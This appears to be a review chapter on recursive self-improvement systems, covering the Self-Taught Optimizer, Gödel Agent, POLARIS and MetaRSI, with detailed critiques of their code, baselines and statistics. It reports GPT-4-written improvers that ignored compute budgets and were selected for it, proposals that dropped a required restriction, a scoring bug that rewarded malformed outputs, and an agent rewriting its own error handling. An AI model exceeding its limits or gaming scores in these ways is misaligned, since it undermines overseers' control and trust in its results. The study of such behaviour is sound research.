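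Using a model for mutation doesn't guarantee a useful search. Another of GPT-4's genetic algorithms prompts the model only to "mutate" one program or "crossover" two. It picks parents at random and uses scores only to record the best program seen, so neither the prompts nor the selection steers the population towards better programs. The printed code also mishandles its variables and would stop with an error before finishing a generation.

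In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) studied what happens when a model repeatedly mutates a program and nothing selects among the results. They ran chains of 300 mutations in a small language for controlling an agent on a grid. The typical chain passed through only about 10 different program structures, against about 143 when a conventional operator replaced random branches of the program. (Random replacement works in that setting because the language guarantees that any new branch fits.) The average rose from 1.7 structures when the prompt asked for "a small mutation" to 140 when it asked for "exploratory modifications". The count also varied widely between models, and one reasoning model reached 225. Gurkan and colleagues leave open whether selection would make the models produce more varied programs.

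*Satori-SWE* (2025) evolves fixes for software bugs. It uses a language model to mutate them, for the same reason as Lehman and colleagues, but reports that models with ordinary fine-tuning struggle to refine an existing fix.

GPT-4 also wrote an improver that gets more varied proposals without a genetic algorithm. It sends five prompts, each with a different hint, such as trying another data structure or reducing memory use. All five hints are about efficiency, so they help little if a program's main problem is wrong answers.

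### One function at a time

A less common strategy is to divide the program into functions and work on each separately. Suppose a program has four faulty functions, and GPT-4 has a 0.3 chance of fixing each one in a single attempt. If it rewrites the whole program at once, and the chances are independent, it fixes all four with probability 0.3⁴ = 0.0081, or about once in 123 attempts.

Suppose the model has a 30% chance of fixing each of four functions in one attempt. If it makes four attempts at each function and keeps one that works, its chance of fixing a given function rises to 1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.76, and its chance of fixing all four is 0.76⁴, or about 33%. With sixteen attempts at the whole program, the chance that at least one succeeds is only 12%. With 40 attempts in total, the chance of success is 89% when the functions are fixed separately and 28% when the whole program is attempted each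 time. Replies for single functions are also shorter and cost less.

This calculation assumes that the score rises when a single function improves. If the program scores zero until all four work, the search has to test combinations, and four versions of each of four functions make 4⁴ = 256 programs. In *Parsel* (2022), an earlier system from Zelikman and other colleagues, a language model writes several versions of each function, and the system tests combinations of them against requirements such as expected outputs. That suits tests that take little compute, but 256 evaluations would far exceed the printed budget of 37.

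GPT-4's own version misses most of the benefit because it mistakenly inserts each new function into the original program instead of the best program so far. In the example above, it could find an improvement for each of the four functions and still return a program with only one of them fixed.

The strategy could also work well on ordinary programs but badly on the improver's own code. The code finds functions by looking for a definition followed by indented lines. The seed improver is a single function whose prompt text isn't indented, so the search would cut it off partway through the prompt, and GPT-4 would be asked to improve a fragment.

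### Simulated annealing and temperature schedules

Each search described so far can get stuck when a program needs two changes and the first one alone lowers the score. Simulated annealing deals with this by sometimes accepting a worse program. It accepts every improvement, and accepts a decline with probability e^(Δ/T), where Δ is the candidate's score minus the current program's score and T is a temperature. T falls during the search, so the algorithm becomes less likely to accept a given decline.

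In GPT-4's version, the temperature T starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.6 after each pass. If scores range from 0 to 1, a candidate that scores 0.1 worse has a 90% chance of being accepted on the first pass, 85% on the second and 46% on the fifth. A search this short would need a much lower starting temperature to become selective.

In practice, the search would normally end before the temperature drops, because the code allows only five model calls in total and Python's default settings make it send at least five requests in parallel on the first pass. It then returns its current program, which may be worse than one it abandoned earlier. The idea is sound for code with many dead ends, but this implementation chooses almost at random.

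GPT-4 used one variable for both this temperature and the language model's temperature, although they are separate settings. Zelikman and colleagues think an analogy between the two may have led GPT-4 to the strategy.

A temperature schedule changes only the language model's temperature. One common form sets the temperature to the fraction of the budget that remains, with a minimum of 0.1, so early replies vary more than later ones. This is easy to implement correctly because it doesn't change the selection rule, and a poor schedule wastes only some of the replies.

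### Bandits and upper confidence bounds

A gambler in front of several slot machines has to choose between the machine that has paid best so far and others that might pay better. Mathematicians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after the old nickname for slot machines. One standard solution gives each option an upper confidence bound, which is its average score plus a bonus for having had few tries:

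bound = average score + √(2 ln N / n)

Here n is the number of times the gambler has tried this option and N is the total number of tries. Suppose one program averages 0.60 over 20 tries and another averages 0.55 over 2. The bounds are 0.60 + 0.56 = 1.16 and 0.55 + 1.76 = 2.31, so the method tries the second program next, despite its lower average.

The method fits the problem because utilities are noisy and model calls are scarce. GPT-4 applied it in two ways. One improver treats programs as the slot machines and uses the bounds to choose which of its three best programs to work on. But it builds its prompt from the original program before the search starts, so the model never receives the chosen one. It also scores each program only once, so later tries shrink the bonus without making the score more certain.

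The other improver treats model temperatures as the slot machines, to learn which temperature produces the best code. It causes an error at the start by looking for the best entry in an empty table of temperatures. Putting a few temperatures in the table beforehand would remove this first obstacle.

### Ten rounds of self-improvement

Zelikman and colleagues print one improver that came out of ten rounds and describe how it developed. In the first round, GPT-4 made the temperature depend on the number of calls used. The next change ended the search early if it stopped finding improvements, and varied the number of replies per call. At the seventh step, GPT-4 added random switching between "explore" phases at a higher temperature and "exploit" phases at the normal one. At the eighth, it counted the improvements from each kind of phase and used the counts to adjust how often the search explores.

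Explore phases were a fairly substantial late addition, but later changes tended to be smaller refinements that kept the central idea, such as storing scores, adding hints to a list or adding a temperature schedule, even though the seed's prompt includes an instruction to produce something novel and non-trivial. This is the impression Zelikman and colleagues formed from reading the code; they did not measure novelty. One plausible reason is that a completely new design has to beat a program with all the accumulated features on its first attempt, while a small addition only has to avoid breaking that program.

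The finished program keeps a list of its three best solutions, gives better ones more replies, lowers the temperature and balances exploring against exploiting. But like the first bandit, it writes the prompt only once, around the original program, so the three best solutions never reach the model. Like the seed, it therefore asks repeatedly for improvements to the same starting point, at varying temperatures.

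It also subtracts the number of replies, rather than the number of calls, from its budget of calls. Under the printed budget of six calls, the first batch of six replies brings the count to zero and the main loop ends after one pass, so the schedule and the early stopping have very little effect. The researchers could adjust the budget, so this run may have had a larger one. The counter from the eighth step divides by zero if nothing has beaten the starting program by the counter's first update.

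The program emerged from ten rounds of selection despite this, because the loop selects for scores and a feature that does nothing doesn't lower the score. The improver that Zelikman and colleagues chose from a four-round run for their tests on other tasks has a similar unused feature. It requests replies at temperatures of 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, then calculates new temperatures that it never uses. Its behaviour differs from the seed's because it requests 18 replies under the printed budget instead of 6.

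Code that GPT-4 proposed can also be harmful even if it is never selected. The researchers had GPT-4 write 10,000 separate improvements to the seed, and under 1% of them dropped a restriction they were meant to keep.

### How new were the strategies?

Zelikman and colleagues were surprised that GPT-4 proposed scaffolding techniques that researchers introduced only after September 2021, when its training data ended. Their main example is beam search, which resembles Tree of Thoughts.

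That date isn't a strict limit, because OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives September 2021 as the cutoff for the vast majority of the training data but notes in a footnote that a small amount was more recent. The more recent data can't have included the Tree of Thoughts paper, since Zelikman and colleagues mainly used a version of GPT-4 from March 2023, two months before that paper appeared. It could have included *Evolution through Large Models*, from June 2022, or *Parsel*, from that December, but they could not check because they had no access to the details of the training data.

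GPT-4 probably did not copy Tree of Thoughts. GPT-4 and the Princeton and Google DeepMind researchers could each have started from the same old idea. Beam search was already a textbook method, and Yao and colleagues trace their approach to work on problem solving that Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon began in the 1950s.

In an appendix on novelty, Zelikman and colleagues accept that GPT-4 did not invent genetic algorithms or simulated annealing, and that dividing a problem into parts is an old idea. They knew of no earlier scaffold based on simulated annealing, but researchers had used the technique in 2020 to paraphrase sentences. They add that almost any new search method can be described as a variant of an existing one, so whether a method is new is partly subjective. They claim novelty for searching for such methods automatically and applying them to a program that improves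 itself. This claim is fair for the Self-Taught Optimizer as a whole, but the credit for that novelty belongs to the system's human designers.

GPT-4's own contribution was to adapt existing algorithms by deciding which part a language model should perform. Tree of Thoughts and Parsel did the same. GPT-4 had mixed results, since only a small subset of its genetic algorithms used the model for both mutation and crossover, and many others shuffled characters. Later systems also used familiar techniques. Gödel Agent (2024) switched to a search algorithm, and Hyperagents (2026), a system in which one agent edits both itself and the agent that solves the task, added memory and performance tracking.

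GPT-3.5, a weaker model, also proposed genetic algorithms and local search. Zelikman and colleagues thought its ideas were generally reasonable and creative, but its code was often too simple or wrong. This suggests that recalling a method is easier than implementing it.

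## How much better the Self-Taught Optimizer's improvers were

With GPT-4, the average score of the Self-Taught Optimizer's improvers rose over the first three rounds. The seed improver started at 61% on the parity task, where guessing scores 50% and a perfect score is possible. Zelikman and colleagues then tried one of the better improvers from these runs on five other tasks, and it beat the seed on all of them, by 1.5 to 54 points.

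### Learning parity with noise

In the parity task, a string's label is 1 if an odd number of the bits in a hidden subset are ones, and 0 otherwise. For example, if the subset is the first and third of four bits, 1011 gets a 0 and 0110 gets a 1. A program given the labels of 1000, 0100, 0010 and 0001, which are 1, 0, 1 and 0, can read off the subset directly. With less convenient strings, it can find the subset by solving linear equations.

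If noise flips the label of 0100 to 1, the same reasoning gives the first three bits as the subset. This subset has only one extra bit, but the program now mislabels every string whose second bit is 1, which is half of all strings. Any other wrong subset also gives the right label exactly half the time. To cope with noise, a program needs more examples and must find the subset that agrees with most of the labels.

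In the experiment, each instance had ten bits, and each bit had a 30% chance of belonging to the subset. The program received 100 labelled strings, about 5% of them with the wrong label, and had to label 20 new ones. The score function shown to GPT-4 allowed a tenth of a second per instance, although an appendix gives the limit as two seconds.

Researchers conjecture that the problem is intractable for long strings, but ten bits have only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible subsets, so the natural solution is to try them all. The right subset agrees with about 95 of the 100 labels, while a wrong one agrees with about 50 on average. Even the best of the 1,023 wrong subsets typically agrees with only about 66, so exhaustive search almost never picks the wrong one. Checking all the subsets together with matrix multiplication should take only a few milliseconds, but an ordinary Python loop could take more than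 a tenth of a second and score zero.

The seed's 61% therefore leaves 39 points of room for improvement, but most of it depends on a single idea. The score function gave GPT-4 the number of bits (ten), so an improver can do very well if it gets GPT-4 to write a fast exhaustive search once and then selects that reply. Some programs score in between, because about 15% of instances have a subset of one bit or none, which simple learning methods can usually find. A program that solved only those instances would average about 57%. Even so, the task mostly tests how reliably an improver finds one short, familiar program, and is a weaker test of whether it can keep making a program better step by step.

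### The curve and the baselines

Zelikman and colleagues ran the process five times. After each round, they measured how well the current improver's parity programs did on 50 instances that the run had not used. The mean over the five runs started at the seed's 61% and rose through the third round. They plotted the means with error bars of one standard error but did not publish a table of values.

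They also tested two simple improvers for comparison, ten times each. One prompted GPT-4 for a single improvement and returned it without checking its score. It averaged 57.7% when programs with errors were excluded and 49.6%, no better than guessing, when they were included. If a program with an error scores zero, about 14% of attempts failed.

The other baseline was a greedy improver, which requested as many replies as it was allowed, kept the best program, and repeated this until the budget ran out. It scored 64.2%, with a standard error of 0.9 points. This baseline is the more important one because the seed uses only a sixth of the replies the printed budget permits. A later improver has to beat 64.2%, not just the seed's 61%, to show that its gain comes from more than using more of the budget.

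The greedy improver did surprisingly badly for the number of calls it made. If every program either found the right subset or did no better than guessing, the seed's 61% means that it found a working program in 22% of its runs, with six replies per run. If every reply also had the same independent chance of success, 36 replies would succeed 77% of the time, for an average score of about 89%. One likely reason the greedy improver fell short is that it keeps asking GPT-4 to improve its best program. If that program is a mediocre classifier, GPT-4 may adjust it repeatedly without ever trying exhaustive search.

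GPT-4 also tended to make its programs too elaborate. With the weaker GPT-3.5, the seed scored 65%, higher than with GPT-4. Zelikman and colleagues attribute this mainly to GPT-4 writing more complex programs that ran out of time, such as a neural network that trained for a thousand passes over the data. (GPT-3.5's lead did not last, because its average fell over the following rounds.)

### Why a run can get worse

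The rising curve is an average across runs, and the score in a single run can fall from one round to the next. Zelikman and colleagues attribute this to noisy scores and to the difference between writing good parity programs and writing good improvers.

The noise is large compared with the gains. Suppose again that each run of an improver yields either a perfect parity program or one that guesses, and that six candidates are all exactly as good as the seed. A candidate's average over five test runs would then have a standard deviation of about 9 points. The best of the six would appear about 12 points better than it was, and would lose that advantage on the 50 unseen instances.

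The held-out test compares improvers by the parity programs they write, not by the improvers they write, which would have taken far more resources to test. The rise is therefore evidence that the improvers got better at writing parity programs, but not that they got better at rewriting improvers, even though the second-round improver wrote the third-round one. The seed might have done just as well if it had done all the rewriting itself, starting each time from the latest improver. Zelikman and colleagues report no such frozen-improver control.

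### Five other tasks

For the transfer test, Zelikman and colleagues chose an improver that had done well on parity after four rounds and ran it on five new tasks without changing its code further. The third column below gives the score of the program that both improvers started from.

| Task | What the program has to do | Starting program | Seed improver | Selected improver | Difference in points |
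|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| String grid distance | Find a string of As and Bs at a given distance from another | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% | 12.4 |
| Modified quadratic assignment | Assign facilities to locations, given flows, distances and preferences | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% | 1.5 |
| 3SAT | Find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% | 53.9 |
| Maxcut | Divide a network in two, with as much link weight as possible between the groups | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% | 15.5 |
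| Parity without noise | Label new strings when all the example labels are correct | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% | 22.4 |

The average difference is 21 points, but 3SAT accounts for half of the total. Its scoring helps explain the large jump. Each formula has 50 variables and 200 clauses, and the program has 10 milliseconds to solve it. In the printed score function, running out of time on one formula out of 100 reduces the whole score to zero. A change that makes a program slightly faster can therefore raise its score from zero to nearly full marks.

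Quadratic assignment is at the other extreme. Its starting program was already a simulated annealing search that GPT-4 had written, which may have left less to gain. The paper also doesn't explain how it rescaled the scores. Under the printed score function, a random assignment would average more than 50, not 0.5, so the percentages must come from some rescaling. The function's instructions allow a program 500 milliseconds, but its code stops the program after 10 milliseconds.

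Zelikman and colleagues picked the improver in the table for its parity results, so a lucky parity score alone does not explain its lead on the other tasks. But it came from a good run, and an average run might have produced an improver that transferred less well. Parity without noise is also so close to the original task that the result there is weak evidence of transfer.

The table has no error bars, and the paper does not state how many times each improver ran. These omissions matter most for tasks with nearly all-or-nothing scores. If each 3SAT figure were an average of five runs that scored either 0 or 100%, the 54-point difference would have a standard error of about 27 points. The consistent direction of the differences across five tasks is better evidence than the size of any one of them.

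Part of the advantage probably came from the number of replies each improver requested, which was 18 for the selected improver and 6 for the seed. Both start from the original program each time, so treating the replies as independent attempts is more reasonable here than for the greedy improver. If the replies are independent and scores are all-or-nothing, tripling the seed's replies would raise its score from 21% to 51% on 3SAT and from 59% to 73% on parity without noise, a little over half of the difference in each case. The selected improver's wider range of temperatures could account for some of the rest, as could chance. The paper does not include a seed that requested 18 replies, which would have been a useful baseline.

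### An accuracy of over 1000%

An early version of the parity score function had a bug. It calculated accuracy by comparing the array of predictions with the array of true labels and dividing the number of matches by the number of test strings. Zelikman and colleagues had not considered that a program might return its predictions in an array of a different shape. When this happened, the function returned an "accuracy" of over 1000% instead of an error.

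If the predictions form a column and the labels form a row, Python's numpy library compares every prediction with every label. With 20 test strings, that makes 400 comparisons, and about half match even if the program is guessing. Dividing those 200 matches by 20 strings gives a score of 10, or 1000%, which barely depends on whether the predictions are right.

This mistake does more damage in a self-improving loop than in an ordinary program, where it would produce one absurd number for somebody to notice. The improver returns the highest-scoring program, so one reply with the wrong array shape beats every correct solution. The meta-utility then gives a very high score to the improver that produced that reply, which makes it likely to write the next improver. GPT-4 doesn't need to look for the bug, because a common programming error is enough to trigger it.

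Budget limits failed in the same way when the researchers did not strictly enforce them. Most of the programs that GPT-4 wrote kept to the limits at first, but those that ignored them scored better, so the improver selected them.

The parity bug was easy to spot because it produced accuracies above 100%, but a bug that raised scores from 60% to 90% would have looked like a real improvement. The corrected function flattens both arrays before comparing them, but the printed function for parity without noise still lacks this step. The printed code can differ from the code that the researchers ran, and the results show no sign that the bug returned. If it had, one score of 1000% among fifty ordinary ones would have raised the average by about 18 percentage points.

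### What the researchers concluded, and later work

Zelikman and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 can write code that improves itself by calling GPT-4, and that the resulting improvers produce better programs across several algorithmic tasks. They do not call this full recursive self-improvement, because the language model stays the same. They also do not believe the scaffolds were better than those experts engineer by hand. This is a judgement rather than an experimental result, since the only hand-written improvers they report testing were the seed and the two simple baselines. They still warn that people may misjudge what future models can do if nobody tests them with strong scaffolds.

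The code is public, but no one appears to have published a repeat of the original experiment with a model from 2025 or 2026. A repeat would probably need a harder task, because if a newer model writes a fast exhaustive search on its first attempt, the seed improver already scores close to 100% and no later improver can do noticeably better.

Later researchers have mostly adopted the idea and the form of the comparison. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, count the original experiment as a swap test with mixed results, and *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) cites it and makes a similar comparison with a newer system. Whether extra replies would have done as well also remains a relevant question. *Dalek* (2026) cites a finding by Wang and colleagues (2026) that, with equal budgets, automatically evolving the code around a model does not consistently beat spending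 more computation on each task.

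## Gödel Agent, 2024: an agent that edits its running code

In the Self-Taught Optimizer, GPT-4 can rewrite the improver but not the short, human-written loop that runs it. *Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) moved the loop into the code the model can change. The system is an agent, a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses what to do next. One option is to replace any function in the running program.

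### One update for the solver and the improver

Gödel Agent works on an ordinary task, such as answering maths questions, and on its own improver in the same run. Yin and colleagues call the code that answers the questions the policy, π. A utility U runs the policy in its task environment E, here a set of practice questions, and returns a score r. With a fixed improver I, each step has the form

π_{t+1} = I(π_t, r_t), where r_t = U(E, π_t).

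The policy changes from step to step, but I has no time index because it stays as its designers wrote it. Meta Agent Search, which Shengran Hu, Cong Lu and Jeff Clune had published two months earlier, works this way. A language model called the meta agent designs new task agents, but it can't change the search procedure it is part of.

In Gödel Agent, a step is instead

π_{t+1}, I_{t+1} = I_t(π_t, I_t, r_t, g),

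where g is a general goal written in English. The current improver takes both the policy and its own code as input, and it can return new versions of both.

The score r_t still measures only the policy. The Self-Taught Optimizer gave every candidate improver a meta-utility, but Gödel Agent has no score for improvers. The language model has to judge a change to the improver by reading the code or by seeing whether later policies get better. Gödel Agent also has no built-in rule for choosing among candidates. New code takes effect as soon as the model writes it, and the agent returns to an earlier version only if the model makes another edit to restore it.

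The system is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which can rewrite its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial. Gödel Agent can also read and rewrite all of its own code, but it doesn't prove that its changes are beneficial. Yin and colleagues leave open whether it could ever reach a theoretical optimum.

### How a program replaces its own functions

Python makes this kind of editing easy. Each time a program calls a function, Python looks up the function's name in a table and runs whatever code it finds there. A program can change the table while it runs, which programmers call monkey patching. A much simplified version of Gödel Agent would look like this:

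```
def solver(question):
    return ask_model(question)

def improve():
    new_code = ask_model("Here are our code and score. Rewrite any function.")
    exec(new_code, globals())    # new functions replace old ones of the same name
    improve()                    # Python looks up "improve" again
```

If the model's reply defines a function called `solver`, every later call to `solver` runs the new version. The program reads its own code by going through the variables, functions and classes in memory and putting their source code into the prompt.

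The last line shows why Yin and colleagues made the main function recursive, meaning that it calls itself. If `improve` were an ordinary loop, the running copy would continue with its old instructions even after a new `improve` entered the table. The recursive call looks up the name again and starts the new version.

The full system starts by reading its own code and scoring the initial policy. The improvement function then sends the language model the code, the score and the goal, and the model replies with a list of actions, which the program carries out in order. There are four basic actions:

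- `self_inspect` reads the current code of both the policy and the improver.
- `interact` runs the current policy on the practice questions and returns its score.
- `self_update` replaces the policy, the improver or both with code that the model has written.
- `continue_improve` calls the improvement function again.

Yin and colleagues added four tools because the models of the time needed help. Three let the model write out an analysis before acting, run code, and call a language model for advice. With the fourth, if an action failed, the program dropped the remaining actions in that step and showed the model the error message in the next step.

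The goal prompt doesn't mention the task, so the model has to work it out from the feedback. But the prompt does contain a fair amount of human advice. It includes instructions to analyse before acting, study low-scoring examples, and leave every function's interface unchanged. It also lists techniques such as a debate between models, stepping back to a more abstract version of the problem, and assigning roles. The first improver therefore starts with a list of methods to try, including three of the hand-designed methods that Yin and colleagues compare the agent with, although they describe it as free of human-designed constraints.

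### Four benchmarks

The researchers ran six independent self-improvement cycles of up to 30 iterations on each of four benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrote the code, and the weaker GPT-3.5 answered the test questions. The starting policy prompted the model to reason step by step (chain of thought). On most benchmarks, the researchers gave the agent 128 practice questions and tested the result on 800 others. GPQA is smaller, so they used 32 questions for practice and 166 for testing.

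| Benchmark | What it tests | Chain of thought | Meta Agent Search | Gödel Agent with GPT-3.5 | Gödel Agent without constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Reading comprehension | 64.2 | 79.4 | 80.9 | 90.5 |
| MGSM | Mathematics in several languages | 28.0 | 53.4 | 64.2 | 90.6 |
| MMLU | Knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | 65.4 | 69.6 | 70.9 | 87.9 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 29.2 | 34.6 | 34.9 | 55.7 |

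The scores are percentages of correct answers, except for DROP, where an F1 score gives partial credit. With GPT-3.5, Gödel Agent clearly beat Meta Agent Search by 10.8 points on MGSM. The margins of error on MGSM, MMLU and GPQA are a little over 3 points either way, so its leads of 1.3 points on MMLU and 0.3 on GPQA could easily be chance. The margins on DROP are only 0.8 points, so its 1.5-point lead there is slightly more than chance in the choice of questions would explain. But these margins don't cover differences between runs, and Yin and colleagues don't report how much the six cycles varied.

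A complete run of Gödel Agent cost about $15, compared with $300 for Meta Agent Search. Yin and colleagues attribute the saving to faster convergence. Most of the $15 was spent on sending the model a growing history of earlier steps.

Gödel Agent's lead over Meta Agent Search on MGSM doesn't show that changing the improver helped, because the two systems also differ in their prompts, tools, feedback and budgets. The researchers also took the Meta Agent Search results from the original publication instead of running it themselves. In their audit of self-improvement studies, Chen and colleagues therefore class this as a comparison with a different method at a different cost, not a swap test or a frozen-improver control.

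The best MGSM solver tells GPT-3.5 that it is a maths problem solver, asks for five step-by-step answers with an instruction to verify each step, and returns the most common answer. Taking the most common of several step-by-step answers is a standard method called self-consistency, which scored only 28.2% as a hand-designed baseline. An instruction to verify each step seems very unlikely to add 36 points.

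Part of the gain may come from simple changes in format. In an analysis written during a run, GPT-4o reported that a solver that made a single call and required a whole-number answer had 45% accuracy on the practice questions. As a check, Yin and colleagues ran the starting prompts 30 times, and accuracy stayed at around 30%. This shows that the agent did more than repeat the same prompt until it got lucky, but not which edits mattered.

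In the last column of the table, the policy could use any model. Yin and colleagues attribute the much higher scores mainly to solvers that called stronger models such as GPT-4o. The utility counts only correct answers, not cost, so switching to a stronger model is an obvious improvement. The extra accuracy comes from another model's weights, so these scores are little evidence of what better code can do for a fixed model.

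### Which tools mattered

The researchers also removed each of the four added tools in turn and repeated the MGSM experiment. The score fell from 64.2% to 49.4% without error handling, 50.8% without the analysis step, 57.1% without the tool for running code, and 60.4% without the tool for calling a language model. Yin and colleagues say the last two drops were smaller because the agent can write those functions itself.

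The large effect of error handling makes sense, because GPT-4o often wrote faulty code and needed the error messages to fix it. The exact sizes of the drops are less certain, because runs varied a good deal and the researchers don't say how many runs each figure represents.

### When an edit ends the run

Yin and colleagues ran 100 more optimization trials on MGSM to see how often optimization went wrong. Performance dropped temporarily in 92% of the trials. The final policy was worse than the initial one in 14%, and 4% stopped unexpectedly.

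Examples of the code include some strange intermediate solvers. At the sixth iteration of one run, the solver answered questions without calling a language model. It searched each question for English words such as "total" or "difference", even though many MGSM questions aren't in English, then added or subtracted the numbers it found. If it recognized nothing, it returned zero. By the twentieth iteration, the solver was calling the model again, with instructions such as "resistant focus on authentic semantic directive flows". Yin and colleagues present these solvers as novel policies but do not give their scores. The solvers look more like the product of a system with no rule against keeping bad changes.

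A bad solver usually does limited damage, because the improver still works and can run the solver, get the low score or error message, and try another change. The unexpected stops typically came from edits to the improvement function. If a bug in the new version prevents it from calling the model for another edit, the program can no longer repair the bug, because repairs depend on that function. The error handling offers only partial protection, since the agent can change that code too.

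The Self-Taught Optimizer avoids this problem by testing a candidate improver before adopting it, and EURISKO had a small block of protected code. Gödel Agent could have used either safeguard, but the agent would then have been unable to edit some of its code.

An improver can also end a run without crashing, by concluding that no improvements are needed. In *From Frontier to Frugal*, Akbar, Qu and colleagues ran the original Gödel Agent code at Amazon with Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model. To guard against runs ending this way, they added an instruction to the goal prompt never to reach that conclusion.

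### The Game of 24

Yin and colleagues looked more closely at runs on the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle that Yao and colleagues had used to test Tree of Thoughts. In one run, the first solver asked a language model for the answer. After six failed attempts to improve this solver, the agent deleted it and wrote an ordinary search program, which reached 100% accuracy.

The program picks two of the numbers, combines them with one of the four operations, puts the result back with the remaining numbers, and repeats until one number is left. Four numbers give only 48 × 24 × 8 = 9,216 such sequences, so a computer can try them all almost instantly. However, the printed version is flawed because, given 4, 6, 1 and 1, it would return "(4 * 6) (24 + 1) (25 - 1) 24", a list of correct steps instead of a single formula. Either the scoring accepted answers in this form or the code that ran was different.

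Abandoning the language model was the right decision, and a system that could edit only prompts could not have made it. But this changed only the solver, so an improver that never changed could have done the same if it could write arbitrary code for the solver.

In several other runs, the agent also changed the solver, but it kept using the language model and refined the method around it. Checking answers with code raised accuracy by more than 10%, and retrying with additional data raised it by more than 15%.

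The agent also made some changes to its improver. The original improver retrieved only error messages, and the agent added a Python library that traces an error back through the code. It also added the ability to run optimizations in parallel, improved the logs and removed redundant code. The detailed error traces could plausibly help, given how much the score depended on error handling. But Yin and colleagues don't measure the effect of any of these changes, and most of them look like routine software maintenance.

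Yin and colleagues report no frozen-improver control, in which the agent could update only the solver, although a complete run cost only about $15. Such a control would have measured the combined effect of the changes to the improver. Without it, their results show that the solver got better and that the improver changed, but not that the changes to the improver made the solver any better.

Another experiment gives a reason to doubt that the improver changed much. The researchers started the agent from solvers of different quality, ranging from prompts that deliberately produced the wrong output format to Tree of Thoughts, which keeps several partial solutions at each step. With strong starting solvers, the agent made small gains quickly and then reached its limit "without further enhancing its optimization capabilities". Weak ones led to larger gains over more steps, but never to a better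 result than Tree of Thoughts. This is hard to reconcile with the search program's 100%, unless that program came from a run outside the comparison. Yin and colleagues attribute the agent's limits to the language models of the time. They also raise the possibility that an agent's code could eventually become too complex for the agent to understand and therefore to improve.

### Smaller models and a repair procedure

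Later experiments with smaller models suggest that the system's performance depends heavily on the model that edits the code. In an experiment by Akbar and colleagues, Qwen3-4B both rewrote the code and answered the questions. Accuracy rose from 75.3% to 76.6% on MGSM and from 77.1% to 79.7% on MMLU. If the tests had 800 questions, as in the original experiment, both gains are within the margin of error. Qwen3-4B also started with higher scores than GPT-3.5, so it had less room to improve.

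Kakade, Srivastava and Karande (2026), in *POLARIS*, had more trouble when they ran the original framework on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, for up to ten hours at a time. Gödel Agent keeps 20 practice examples and its last ten steps in the prompt, and the growing text used up the memory of their graphics processors. When they shortened the history, this happened in fewer runs, but the model began repeating itself and calling tools that did not exist.

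Their own system, POLARIS, keeps the recursive framework but replaces free-form rewriting with a procedure that they call policy repair:

1. The model looks at three or five questions that the solver got wrong. For each one, it explains the failure, suggests a revision and proposes a way to prevent similar failures.
2. It condenses these notes into one or two general strategies that it hasn't used before.
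3. It writes a small patch for each strategy, containing only new or changed lines.
4. It merges the patches into the solver. If the result doesn't run, it tries again, up to three times by default.

Kakade and colleagues tested both systems on MGSM, DROP, GPQA and LitBench, a test of judging creative writing, with two settings for each system. Adding up all the runs gives these totals:

| System | Runs | Improved | No improvement | Failed |
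|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original framework | 40 | 1 | 15 | 24 |
| POLARIS | 80 | 35 | 13 | 32 |

POLARIS failed in 40% of runs and the original framework in 60%, but this difference explains only part of POLARIS's advantage. Among the runs that did not fail, 35 of 48 improved with POLARIS and 1 of 16 with the original framework.

The count of improved runs is probably too high, because Kakade and colleagues judge a run by its best test score at any point. Many of the POLARIS runs had ten or more scored versions of the solver, and each could beat the starting score by luck. POLARIS also accepts a patch if the program runs, without checking whether the score improves.

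The patch that Kakade and colleagues use as their main example shows the danger. It splits the model's reasoning into steps and uses a "logic checker" to validate each one. If a step is invalid, the code adds a note to the reasoning but still returns the original answer, so the patch can't correct a wrong answer. It also requires extra model calls and can crash on unexpected formatting.

The choice of model also mattered. With the slightly larger and newer Qwen3-8B, 13 of 20 POLARIS runs improved. Three other models of similar size, from DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral, consistently failed in early tests because they were poor at calling tools and diagnosing their own errors.

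Chen and colleagues class this, too, as a comparison between different methods with only partly matched budgets, but it suggests that a better improvement procedure can help a small model a great deal. The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from a few well-chosen instructions from the researchers than from the freedom to rewrite everything. But people designed the improvement procedure and wrote its prompts, and the policy updates that Kakade and colleagues describe are changes to the solver.

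## Comparing earlier and later improvers: the experiments of mid and late 2026

Yin and colleagues showed that Gödel Agent changed its own improver, but not that the changes helped. In 2026, several teams tested whether such changes helped in newer systems, most of them in papers from July to October. Some ran swap tests, which give an earlier and a later improver the same starting program. Others ran frozen-improver controls, which compare a run in which the improver can change with one in which it can't.

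*System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest positive result, from a system called MetaRSI. When both started from the same system, MetaRSI's updated improver added 7.2 points and its original improver added 4.9. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test of AIDE². It found no clear difference between a human-built agent and one that the system had discovered, although the discovered agent did better on three of four sets of ordinary tasks.

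### MetaRSI: a scheduler that learns from past runs

MetaRSI improves a language model together with its scaffold. In the main experiments, the model was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, whose weights are public and can be retrained. The system has three procedures for making changes, which Tan and colleagues call operators:

- The data operator turns the model's attempts at practice tasks into training examples.
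- The scaffold operator edits the system prompt, memory, tools and written skills.
- The training operator uses the examples to train a small set of additional weights, a method called low-rank adaptation.

The model is therefore not fixed, unlike in the Self-Taught Optimizer and Gödel Agent.

Each operator follows written instructions for diagnosing failures and proposing changes. A scheduler decides which operator to run next and can also rewrite the operators' instructions. One complete run of this process is called a term. At the end of a term, the system releases an improved version if fixed code approves one. A meta agent then reads the record of the whole term, including which changes led to a released improvement, which proposals were unsuccessful and the resources each step used, and revises the scheduler's instructions. For example, if the scheduler has often ordered training with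 too little data, the meta agent can add an instruction to collect more first.

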